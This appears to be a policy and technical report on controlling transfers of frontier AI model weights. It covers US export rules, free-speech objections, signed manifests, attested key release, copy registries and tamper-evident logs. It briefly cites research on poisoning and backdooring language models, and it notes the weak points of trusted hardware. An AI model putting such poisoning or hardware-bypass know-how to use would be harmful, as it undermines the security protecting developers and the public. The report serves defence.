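*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the rule that abolished 4E091, mainly governs who may use American chips remotely. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit.

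A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Centres that already serve them above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters need a licence to send chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

The rule does not require approval to transfer weights. It may make stolen weights less useful to a company in China, which would find it harder to rent enough chips abroad to run them at scale. A company that has its own chips or needs few would be little affected. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions chips and servers but not weights.

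The rule's design is also relevant to the dispute over queries. BIS required a licence for shipping the chips or putting them to a new use, so it did not have to treat a remote user's session as an export. That is a safer legal basis than the one in the June letter. But the design is weak evidence of what BIS thinks the law allows, because the agency may have preferred a requirement it could enforce against data centre owners.

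No later federal rule had replaced 4E091 by early December 2026. Other governments have similar export laws. The EU and the United Kingdom both control electronic transfers of listed technology, and either could require licences for weights by amending its list, without a new statute. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to secure them, but not to seek approval before handing over a copy. In 2020 China added personalised recommendation algorithms to its catalogue of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. A government could use a similarly broad entry to control some trained models without mentioning weights.

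### Letters, licences, notices and lists

Governments have at least four ways to control a transfer. They can write to one company, publish a licence requirement for everyone, ask for notice in advance or approve a list of recipients. The US government used or proposed all four for AI models between January 2025 and June 2026, though mostly for access to models. A rough comparison for weights looks like this:

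| System | Speed | Predictability | Secrecy | Room for favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | Hours | Low, since nobody knows who is next | High | High, since rivals may get no letter |
| Published licence requirement | Months to write, then weeks or months for each application | High, if it states the tests | Public rule, confidential applications | Lower, since everyone faces the same rule |
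| Advance notice | A fixed wait | Moderate, depending on the grounds for objecting | Usually confidential | Moderate, since officials choose when to object |
| List of approved recipients | Immediate for those on it | High for them, unless officials can remove them at will | Depends on whether the list and criteria are public | High if the criteria are secret |

Speed is the best argument for letters. If a developer were about to send dangerous weights to a front company, a rule that took months to write would come too late. BIS can also send a letter without the agreement of other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the June letter did not go through the interagency process used for licences, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications.

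But when the government acted quickly in June, Anthropic lost two products worldwide and its customers had no notice. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he had used, whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether Commerce skipped the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Another developer could not have told from the June 12 letter whether its own model might face the same controls.

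Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report behind the order, invests in Anthropic but also builds competing models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. None of this shows that Commerce acted for a bad reason, but outsiders could at least check whether it did if Commerce published a test and applied it to every developer.

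A licence requirement can provide that test, but it may be too slow for models. A 1995 executive order gives agencies 90 days to resolve an export licence application or refer it to the president. If closed models lead open ones by about three months, as Epoch AI estimated, a developer could spend that entire lead waiting for permission. A licence for weights would need a much shorter deadline, which officials could extend only if they identified a particular concern.

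Advance notice is quicker because officials need to act only on the transfers that worry them. An executive order of June 2, 2026 proposed a voluntary version for new models, in which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release and help it choose trusted partners for early use. Companies are under some pressure to take part, however. Kessler told the committee that they now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the process. A notice for a transfer of weights would have to name the recipient, the exact version and the site, or officials would have nothing to check. Officials would also need enough staff to read the notices in time.

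A list of approved recipients suits organisations that receive one model after another, such as a national laboratory or a large cloud company. The pathogen programme uses registration in this way, but it also authorises each transfer, and its certificates name the site, the agents and the activities. Lutnick's annex named organisations, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) described the beneficiaries as major US firms and government agencies. There were no public criteria, so a smaller company with equally good security could not know how to qualify, though large companies may well have been the right choice for defending power grids and banks.

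The best arrangement for weights would probably be a published licence requirement with short deadlines and standing approval for recipients that pass regular inspections. Letters would remain for emergencies and lapse after a few weeks unless the other departments confirmed them. As a middle option, BIS can already put a new technology in a temporary category, 0Y521, and publish the control for every company at once. Mayer Brown suggests this for AI models, and BIS used the category in 2020 for software that analyses satellite images with neural networks.

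### The free speech objection

Requiring a licence to transfer weights may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get official permission before they speak. If weights are speech, a developer that needs a licence to send them is like a publisher who has to show a book to a censor.

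An essay in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", because they are made from expression and model expressive activity. If they are, a restriction would have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove a compelling interest and use the least restrictive effective means. The essay concedes that this is contestable, and does not claim that AI should go unregulated.

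The main reply is that people do not use weights to communicate with each other. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers also read source code to learn one another's ideas, whereas weights work mostly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that limits on sending weights apply because of what the weights can do, regardless of what they might express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code.

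Court decisions partly support each side. In 1999, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for copying encrypted DVDs was speech, but upheld an order forbidding a website to post it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Weights are harder to read than either program, so the second case probably fits them better. A licence requirement that covered research papers about a model would be much harder to defend.

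The free-speech objection is weaker against custody rules than against a ban on publishing. A developer that releases open weights offers them to the public, and other researchers can study and build on them, whereas one that sends a closed model to a single customer under a confidentiality agreement has no public audience. Requiring a licence for that transfer restricts commerce more than debate, although a court could still treat the transfer as partly expressive.

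*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that licensing should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The usual model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required that film censors decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that applicants have prompt access to a court. For weights, the government would publish clear standards for approval, decide within a fixed time and justify any refusal to a judge. It could show classified evidence to the judge in private, so these safeguards need not expose how a model might help an attacker.

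The June order had almost none of these protections. Anthropic received no detailed explanation, no deadline for a final decision and no public standard to meet. Adding these protections would leave officials less free to act, and a judge might occasionally let a dangerous transfer go ahead. But most of the protections would also help developers that have no interest in free speech, because a company can prepare an application properly only if it knows what the government will check and when it will answer.

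## Moving the weights and releasing the key

Once the transfer has all the required approvals, engineers at both organisations must move one particular version of the model and be able to show later that they moved nothing else. As the main precaution, the sender encrypts the weights and sends the key by a separate route, so that a thief who takes only the file cannot read it. The sender releases the key after the recipient has met the agreed conditions.

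### Fixing the files and signing the manifest

A frontier model's weights are usually split across dozens or hundreds of files, called shards. Running the model also takes a configuration file that describes the architecture and a tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. The sender first copies exactly these files to storage where nobody can alter them. Otherwise, an engineer who updates a checkpoint during the transfer could leave the recipient with shards from two different versions. The sender should also check for files that don't belong in the copy. A training directory may hold earlier checkpoints and other records for resuming training, which a recipient that only wants to run the model doesn't need.

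Next, the sender computes a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of each file. A hash made with SHA-256, a common standard, is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. With 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible hashes, two different files will not share one by accident. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files produce the same hash on purpose.

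The hashes go into a manifest, a document that lists what the delivery contains. Makers of connected devices already use manifests when they send out new firmware, the software built into a device. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) describes the manifest as a concise, machine-readable document that describes and protects the firmware images. A manifest for weights should give the name, size and hash of every file, so that the recipient notices a missing shard. It should also name the recipient, cite the approval and carry an expiry date. Without those details, somebody could use a genuine manifest to justify a second delivery to another organisation.

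The sender signs the manifest with a private key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. The recipient needs to get that public key before the transfer, for example when the two sides sign the contract. If it arrives with the files, an impostor could have supplied the files, the manifest, the signature and the key, and the check would still pass. Signing can also enforce the rule that neither the business team nor the security officer may release weights alone. Each holds a separate signing key, and the software that sends the files rejects any manifest that lacks either signature.

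A compressed version of the model needs its own entry, because its hashes differ from the original's even if it behaves almost identically. If the sender signs only the full version and the recipient runs a four-bit compressed version, the signature doesn't cover the model in use. Sharif has proposed a format for signing both full and compressed weights. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards.

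The sender then encrypts the files with a new random key for each transfer. If that key leaks, it opens only one package, and the sender can tell which recipient the package was for. A separate hash of the encrypted package lets a courier or storage company confirm that the package is intact without being able to read its contents.

Quantum computers are a longer-term concern, mainly for the methods two computers use to agree on a key over a network. An eavesdropper could record a transfer now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. US executive orders call for a move by 2031 to encryption that resists quantum computers, according to TII (2026), a research institute in Abu Dhabi that helps develop such encryption. The danger is smaller for weights than for state secrets, because open models will probably have overtaken today's best model long before anyone can read the recording.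 Still, a developer building a new transfer system has little reason to choose the older methods.

### A network link or an escorted drive

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) per second needs 800 seconds to send it, or about 13 minutes. The time changes in proportion to the speed of the link and the size of each weight:

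| Link speed | One trillion weights at one byte each | The same weights at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 19 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

These are best cases, since they assume that the link carries nothing else and never has to resend data. Even so, a fast link is much faster than a drive. Writing one terabyte to a drive at a gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes and reading it back takes as long again, not counting the time to transport the drive. But speed will rarely determine the choice between them when approval has taken weeks.

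The better argument for a drive is that it lets the developer keep its outgoing links slow. RAND's SL4 includes hardware limits on the rate of output. At 10 megabits per second, copying the weights out would take nine days, whether the transfer was approved or a theft. If the developer lifts the limit for 13 minutes to send the weights, a thief who is already inside could use those minutes too. A dedicated link between two named machines, which staff physically disconnect afterwards, reduces that risk, and a drive avoids it. If the receiving network is as isolated as Venado's, somebody has to carry the weights in anyway.

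A drive has its own drawbacks. It is an extra copy that somebody has to erase or destroy, and it could introduce malicious software when staff plug it into a machine inside the secure area. It can also be left unguarded. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins Archive*, a list of penalties from the health department's inspector general, records that a Virginia company paid $50,000 in October 2007 to settle allegations that included keeping toxins packaged for shipping in an unsecured place where anybody could reach them. The company denied liability. A drive on a loading dock is just as exposed, although a thief can't read it if it is encrypted.

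Encryption also changes what an escort is for. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI encrypted the drives it took to Los Alamos in briefcases. The armed guard was the model's only protection between the two buildings unless the drives were encrypted, in which case the guard mainly protected the laboratory from the delay that losing them would cause.

Encryption protects the weights in transit only if the key is kept apart from the drive. The key should therefore take a different route, even though a typical key is only 32 bytes long and would be easy to send in the same briefcase. The sender should hold it until the recipient confirms that the package has arrived intact. If the package disappears on the way, the sender can destroy every copy of the key, and whoever has the drive will probably never read it.

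### Checking the delivery and signing for it

The recipient should check the encrypted package against its hash before asking for the key. It then decrypts the package on a machine without other connections, hashes every file, and compares the results with the manifest. The files stay in quarantine until all the hashes match. A mismatch usually means a file was damaged in transit, but the recipient can't tell damage from tampering from the hash alone, so it should report the mismatch before requesting another copy.

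The recipient then signs a receipt that states who checked the files, on which machine, at what time and with what result. The receipt should include the hash of the manifest, which ties it to one delivery. Because the manifest already contains the correct hashes, a dishonest or careless recipient could copy them out without checking the files. The sender can prevent this by choosing a random number after delivery and asking for a hash of that number joined to the files. Only someone who can read the complete files can compute this hash, and the sender can check it by computing the same hash from its own copy.

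The record should give separate times for delivery and decryption. Under the pathogen rules, receipt takes place when an approved person opens the package, and the nearest equivalent for weights is the release of the key. The recipient can't read the file it is storing until the key is released, at which point it has a working model and full responsibility for it.

Receipts can also be false. In March 2009 a Missouri company paid $110,000 to settle allegations of three unauthorised transfers of select agents, according to the health department's record of penalties. It had allegedly sent documents to the CDC indicating that two of the transfers had not yet happened, when it already had the material. The company denied liability. The service that releases the key to the weights can log the time on its own machines, so a misdated receipt would contradict a record the recipient doesn't control.

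### Toxic ricin at a training centre

The Center for Domestic Preparedness in Anniston, Alabama, belongs to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and trains firefighters, nurses and other emergency workers. Some of its courses used small amounts of ricin, a poison found in castor beans. In November 2016 the centre found out that the ricin it had been buying since 2011 was fully toxic, not the much less dangerous form it thought it was getting.

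According to the centre's figures in Police Magazine, 9,648 students had taken the ricin training since it began in February 2012. FEMA later emailed 11,078 former students, some of whom may never have handled ricin. Fox News' *Training center mistakenly exposed students to deadly ricin* reported that the students wore full protective gear and that FEMA said there was no sign any had come to harm. In December 2016 a congressional committee asked FEMA whether the gear was good enough. The *Anniston Star* later reported that the Army had warned FEMA in 2013 about uncertified masks at the centre.

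The mistake came to light while the centre was placing another order, when the vendor described the earlier product as toxic ricin (Thornton, 2017, *Congress gets answers on Anniston CDP's Ricin mix-up*). No inspection or test had caught it. Further messages established that every previous shipment had also been toxic ricin.

The centre said the vendor's paperwork was the cause, but the vendor's manager said the company had never sold the less toxic form and had always labelled the toxic one correctly (Government Technology, *Congressional Panel Demands Answers on Ricin at Anniston's Center for Domestic Preparedness*). *USA Today* also found that the labels were accurate (cited in Becker's Hospital Review, *9.6k emergency trainees accidentally exposed to lethal toxin*). But GAO wrote in October 2017 that the laboratory had "inadvertently sent" the toxic form (quoted in Food Safety News, *GAO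 says USDA needs to tighten up policies at certain labs*, 2017). When the centre announced that it would resume the training, it still said that the product was more toxic than the one it had ordered (EMS World, *Center for Domestic Preparedness to Resume Live-Agent Training*).

FEMA asked the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security to investigate, who does not appear to have published a finding on the cause. The labels are the best evidence available, and they support the vendor's account. If they were accurate, anyone who had compared the label on the first container with what the centre meant to buy could have caught the mistake in 2011.

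A federal form might have required that comparison, but small amounts of toxin are exempt. FEMA said the centre never had more than 100 milligrams of ricin, which was the limit at the time and is a tenth of the limit now. In June 2018 an unnamed Florida company paid $100,000 to settle an allegation that it had sent a toxin to an unregistered organisation without CDC's authorisation, according to HHS OIG's *Florida Company Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2018). The Anniston vendor was also in Florida, but the notice doesn't identify the toxin or the recipient, so the case may be unrelated.

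### What a matching hash proves

A transfer of weights could go wrong in the same way as the ricin orders, even if every hash is correct. Suppose an engineer picks the wrong folder and sends a version from before safety training. The sender's software hashes those files, lists them in a manifest and signs it. The recipient's hashes match, both sides sign, and the recipient has a model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The matching hashes prove only that the recipient has the files the sender listed in the manifest.

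To catch this, the recipient should check the delivery against the hash of the tested version, which the agreement and the approval should have recorded before the manifest was made. A short acceptance test is a useful second check. The sender supplies a few hundred prompts with the approved version's answers, and the recipient runs the prompts on the delivered model and compares the answers. These can vary slightly between kinds of hardware, but a version without safeguards would be obvious within minutes. An equivalent test in Anniston would have meant analysing the powder, which a training centre may not have been equipped to do.

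A match also doesn't show that the model was safe when the sender hashed it. If someone tampered with the training data or the weights beforehand, the hash and any later signature will be valid for the tampered version. Sharif's draft cites research in which attackers planted harmful changes in compressed models and got 88.7% of them past all the standard security checks, and other work suggesting that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a language model of any size. Sharif uses these figures to argue for a proposal, but the general problem is real.

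A valid signature doesn't establish that the recipient is permitted to run the model. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) gives an example in which a model enters an isolated network as part of one signed file. The signature is valid, but the receiving computing cluster checks an accompanying list of components and blocks the model because its licence isn't acceptable. A recipient of frontier weights could automate checks on other terms in the same way, such as the expiry date or the machines on which the model may run. The software has to be able to read those terms, which is a good reason to put them in the manifest as well as the contract.

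A hash also cannot show how many copies exist, or that the recipient is running the model it checked. Sharif's list of known threats includes hosting companies quietly substituting a weaker model for the one a customer expects. The same could happen inside a recipient's data centre, by accident or to save money. Ruling out such a substitution takes evidence from the machine running the model.

### Releasing the key through attestation

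In the simplest arrangement, the sender's security officer gives the key to a named person at the recipient. That person can then decrypt the weights on any machine and hand the key to anyone. An automated system can be stricter by giving the key only to a particular program on a particular machine, after the hardware has supplied evidence of what is running there.

This requires a trusted execution environment, the hardware-protected area that confidential computing uses. The hardware can also hash the software that starts inside this area and sign the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, producing an attestation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends this approach for weights because ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network but not while a program is using it.

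In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing systems, released an open standard for the key-release step, called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Companies usually sell confidential computing as a way to hide a customer's data from the organisation that runs the machines. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that WCM instead "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The standard applies when customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control.

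The process begins with a policy manifest that identifies the weights, the software that may serve them and the hardware evidence required. The model's developer signs it, as does the custodian, WCM's term for the organisation that runs the key service. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes the next steps in detail.

When the recipient starts the serving program, the program requests a challenge from the key broker, a random number that works only once. The hardware includes this number in its attestation, so nobody can reuse old evidence from a machine that has since changed. The program also creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in the attestation. If the policy requires a GPU, the GPU must supply evidence too.

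The broker checks that the signatures lead back to a manufacturer it trusts, that nobody has revoked the certificates and that the evidence is fresh. It then compares the software's measurement with the approved list, using a manifest that its operator fixed in advance. Otherwise, a requester could supply its own policy with valid signatures from the wrong people. If any check fails, the broker does not release the key.

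If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key from the attestation. Only the program that generated the temporary key pair can decrypt it, so someone who forwards another machine's valid attestation receives a key they cannot use.

The program must then renew its permission at agreed intervals, and if a renewal fails, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key from memory. If renewal is hourly, a two-hour broker outage will also take the model offline, but if it is monthly, a recipient that has lost its approval could keep running the model for weeks. Even a small security fix to the software changes its measurement, so the developer must approve and sign each new version before the recipient installs it, or the model won't start.

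The contract should specify who runs the broker. If the recipient runs it, an administrator there might be able to loosen the policy or copy the key, so the sender would again have to trust the recipient's staff. Running the broker at the sender or a neutral company avoids this. But on an isolated network such as Venado's, the broker would have to be inside, where the sender can't reach it, unless the two sides find a way to carry permissions in by hand.

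### What OPAQUE has tested

WCM comes with 91 conformance checks that a developer can run on its own computer. They cover signatures, key release, custody while the model is running and the ancestry of derivatives. The checks are divided into four levels, with 32 at the first, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. All 91 passed when Siddique ran them, and he described the result as a self-test, not an independent certification.

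None of the checks involves a real protected machine. They use synthetic certificates in place of the manufacturers' and don't verify GPU signatures. The public demonstration is even simpler, running the broker and the serving program as one ordinary Python process with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key to the approved software and refused it when he changed the measurement. That is a fair test of the decision rule, but it doesn't load any weights and can't show that the hardware would hide them from an administrator.

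OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence, although it comes from the company that designed the standard. The hardware tested is also well short of what a frontier model needs. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, and the links between the GPUs need protection too.

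The company also reported that two independent builds of its software gave identical output across 5,948 files. This helps guard against tampering, because anyone can check that the program they downloaded comes from the published code. But both builds start from one team's code, so they aren't two separate implementations, and a mistake in the design would appear in both. Siddique's article explains why an open format needs independent implementations, but nobody outside OPAQUE appears to have written one yet. A second team working only from the specification would soon find where it is ambiguous.

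Other companies have built similar systems. In March 2026 Corvex launched Secure Model Weights, which checks the hardware before decrypting a model on somebody else's cloud and exchanges keys by a method meant to resist quantum computers, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* (2026). Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* addresses large clusters, where machines stop and start all the time and each new one needs the key. Ordinary clusters release secrets to any program with the right account, and rely on the cluster's management software to assign accounts correctly. Confidential AI requires an attestation instead. Both descriptions come from the vendors' side, but both designs require evidence before releasing the key. If they also used a common format for that evidence, a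 developer with several customers could write one policy for all of them.

### The limits of trusted hardware

Speed is no longer much of an objection to Nvidia's protected mode. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Most of the delay comes from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the GPU, which affects a large model less because it spends more of its time calculating inside the GPU.

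Hardware protection varies by GPU generation, and published accounts of it disagree. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that the H100 protected neither its memory nor the direct links between GPUs, and that the next generation would encrypt both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links on the newer chips and says the weights are "protected" throughout, including in GPU memory. But *CloakLM* (2026) explains that this memory protection is access control. The hardware restricts which programs can read the memory, but the weights are stored there unencrypted because the GPU reads them constantly and decrypting them each time would slow it too much.

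If *CloakLM* is right, BriefGlance's statement that Corvex keeps weights encrypted within GPU memory is wrong or at least loosely worded. The difference may not matter much against a remote cloud administrator, since access control should keep that person out. It matters more when the recipient owns the building and can open the machines. A sender should ask the manufacturer to state in writing whether weights stay encrypted in GPU memory on the exact chip and settings the recipient will use.

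Approved software is a weak point on any chip. The broker checks that the serving program is the one on the list, but can't check whether that program is safe. As Siddique pointed out, a program with a function that exports data still has that function after passing every check. Developers often add such functions for ordinary purposes, such as backups or debugging. Somebody therefore has to check the code for ways to write out the weights or the key before the measurement goes on the list, and again after each update. *AI Security Priorities* also recommends narrow channels for input and output, which would slow any leak the reviewers missed.

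The promise to wipe the key when a permission expires also depends on the approved software. Siddique warned that a status change in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. The program also needs a clock that the recipient can't set back, or the permission might never expire.

Attestation also relies on the secrecy of signing keys inside the chips. An attacker who extracts a key can send the broker false evidence with a valid signature. Physical attacks on confidential computing chips are documented, according to Pogorelec, and OPAQUE refers its users to that research without claiming to have solved the problem. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody notices the theft. A sender can reduce the risk by having the broker accept only chips that the two sides have listed, so that a key stolen from any other machine is useless.

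Even then, the listed chips sit in the recipient's own racks. Having to open a machine is a serious obstacle for a remote hacker, but much less of one for a recipient with an engineering department and no one watching. Attested key release is therefore most valuable when the sender trusts the recipient as an institution but worries about its administrators, contractors or carelessness. If the sender doubts the institution itself, it should keep the weights and let the recipient query the model instead.

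## Recording every copy and reconciling the records

A recipient that has decrypted the weights will soon have several copies. Its engineers load the files onto more machines to serve more users, the storage system backs them up overnight, and somebody keeps a spare for testing. The sender has an approval and a signed receipt for the original delivery, but neither covers these copies.

Many companies already keep a list of their models, called a model registry. AWS's *Model inventory management*, an older guide from Amazon's cloud business, describes one that tracks each model's versions, owner, training results and approval status. That is enough for an engineer to find the right version, but it is of little use for custody because one entry may stand for a single file or fifty. A registry of copies has a separate entry for each copy.

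### What each entry should contain

The example below is for an invented model, M3, which a developer has delivered to a cloud company.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact release and its number format | M3, release 2, one byte per weight |
| Hash | Fingerprints of the readable weights and of the encrypted package | Two 64-character codes |
| Location | Site, machine and storage volume | Region 1, server 12, volume 4 |
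| Custodian | The organisation and a named person | Cloud company, head of storage |
| Approver | Who approved this copy, and until when | Both approving officers, until June 30 |
| Key status | Whether the key is active, suspended or destroyed, and who can get it | Active, serving program only |
| Parent copy | The copy from which someone made this one | Developer's master copy |
| Derivatives | Entries for models made from this copy | One fine-tuned version |
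| Deletion | Date, method, person responsible and evidence | Blank while the copy exists |

The entry needs two hashes because encrypting a file changes its hash. Someone who searches the discs for the hash of the readable weights will miss an encrypted backup of the same model. Converting the weights to another file format also changes the hash, so a converted copy needs a new hash even though nobody has altered the model.

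If a copy is compromised, the custodian can use the parent field to find every copy and derivative made from it. The CDC had to reconstruct this kind of record for Dugway's anthrax samples. For the same reason, an entry should stay in the registry after the copy is deleted. If staff remove the entry, nobody can later tell whether the copy was deleted or never listed.

Copies in the processors' memory are not worth registering because they vanish when the machines stop, so the registry can treat the whole serving cluster as one location. However, some systems save a crashed program's memory to disc for engineers to study, and that file may contain the weights. The custodian should turn this feature off or register the file.

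A thief could also use a complete registry to find the copies, so few people should be able to read all of it. A storage administrator, for example, needs only the entries for one site.

### The EU's code and RAND's advice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to keep a registry of this kind. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets the objective of "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations" and lists "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored" as a way to achieve it. The chapter also calls for alerts when somebody copies weights to a device the developer doesn't manage. These duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights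 are already public.

The registry that the chapter describes is narrower than the chapter's objective. A list of devices and locations could be complete and still miss a second copy on a listed server. The word "internal" leaves it unclear whether a developer has to list copies in a customer's data centre, though the developer could hardly account for all copies without them. The chapter doesn't specify which fields the registry should contain, who should control it or how often anyone should check it against the discs. A company may replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice to the EU's AI Office.

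Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code, while other developers have to show it another way.

A registry is easier to keep accurate if there are few copies to list. RAND advised developers to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems and to give fewer people access to them. It considered this feasible because most work doesn't require free access to the full weights, and staff can use interfaces that run the model without letting them copy it. The main objection is that having fewer copies can make a service less reliable. RAND acknowledged that commercial models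 usually have to be available online at all times, so companies keep spare copies in case a data centre fails.

Backups are the easiest copies to give up. Unlike customer records, which change every day and may exist nowhere else, weights don't change while a model is running, and the sender still has the original. If the recipient loses its only copy, the sender can deliver another within minutes over a fast link, although an isolated site would have to wait for a courier. So most recipients could exclude the weights from their nightly backups.

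### Keeping a log that nobody can quietly rewrite

The registry lists where the copies are now, and the log records the events that put them there. The custodian should log copying, decryption, export from the secure area, key renewal, administrator access and deletion. Each log entry needs the time, the person or program, the machine, the copy concerned and the approval that allowed the action. The export entries should cover any large file that leaves the area, whatever its name, because a thief would probably disguise the weights. The administrator entries should cover failed attempts and any change to the logging settings. A running model reads its weights constantly, so it makes sense to record when a program opens the files but not every read after that.

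An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. One way to enforce this is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry. In symbols, hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁), where eₙ is the new entry, H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash. If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every later entry. Anyone who has kept the latest hash can recompute the chain and detect the change.

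An administrator who controls the whole log can also recompute the chain, and the false version will be consistent. To limit this, the custodian can send the latest hash to the sender every hour. The sender can then detect changes to any events logged before the last hash was sent, and the hash reveals nothing useful about the entries. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required new website security certificates to appear in similar logs, which are public and append-only.

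Someone other than the people who look after the weights should run the log server, either a separate team with a different manager or an outside company. The storage machines should be able to add entries to the log but not delete them. An administrator who wants to hide a copy then needs an accomplice or has to stop a machine from sending entries. If every machine also sends a short "still running" message each minute, the log's operators will notice when a machine stops sending.

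The sender and the recipient should each keep their own records, because they can observe different things. The recipient logs what happens on its disks, while the sender's key broker logs every release and renewal of a key. If the recipient's registry lists four serving machines and five machines are renewing keys, one machine is missing from the registry. This check misses any copy that somebody has already decrypted and saved elsewhere, because using that copy doesn't require contacting the broker.

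### How one copy becomes six

Suppose the sender's registry lists one copy of M3 at the cloud company, but the company has a working copy in each of three regions and a backup of each. That makes six copies, five of which are unexplained.

The cloud company's registry may not list all six copies. The team that runs the model might list three working copies and not know about the backups, which another team manages. The sender should ask for a list of stored files as well as the registry. The storage bill is a useful check, because it will cover about six terabytes when the sender expected one. The cloud company then searches its discs and backups for files with M3's hashes and for encrypted packages of about the right size. For each file it finds, it checks the log to see who or what created the file, and from which copy.

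| Copy | What the log shows | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1, working | The approved delivery | None needed, as both registries list it |
| Region 1, backup | Nightly backup, which the agreement allows | Add it to both registries |
| Region 2, working | An engineer copied it to speed up the service, without approval | Approve it after a full review, or delete it |
| Region 2, backup | Automatic backup of the engineer's copy | Treat it the same way as the copy it came from |
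| Region 3, working | A default setting created it, and nobody uses it | Delete it and change the setting |
| Region 3, backup | Automatic backup, locked against deletion for 30 days | Withdraw the key now and delete it when the lock ends |

If the approving officers accept the copies in Region 2, four copies will eventually remain. For the first 30 days, however, the correct total is five, because the locked backup still exists. Both registries should list the backup as awaiting deletion rather than deleted.

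Even when the custodian knows why a copy exists, it may not know who has used it. For example, default permissions might have let other teams read the working copy in Region 3 for two months. If the cloud company keeps its access logs for only 30 days, nobody can check who read the copy in the first month, and the registry should list that as unresolved. The custodian should therefore keep access logs for at least as long as the weights are worth stealing. The EU's code requires records of serious incidents to be kept for at least five years, but sets no period for the registry of copies.

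Cloud storage also makes copies that a customer can't see. A provider often spreads one file across several buildings so that it survives a fire or power failure. The total of six counts files, so the number of physical copies is probably higher. A single entry for such a file is reasonable if the same staff and the same key control all of it, but deletion has to reach every part.

Monthly reconciliation would limit how long a copy like the one in Region 3 could go unnoticed. The two sides should also reconcile after any event that moves many files at once, such as a hardware failure or a change of data centre.

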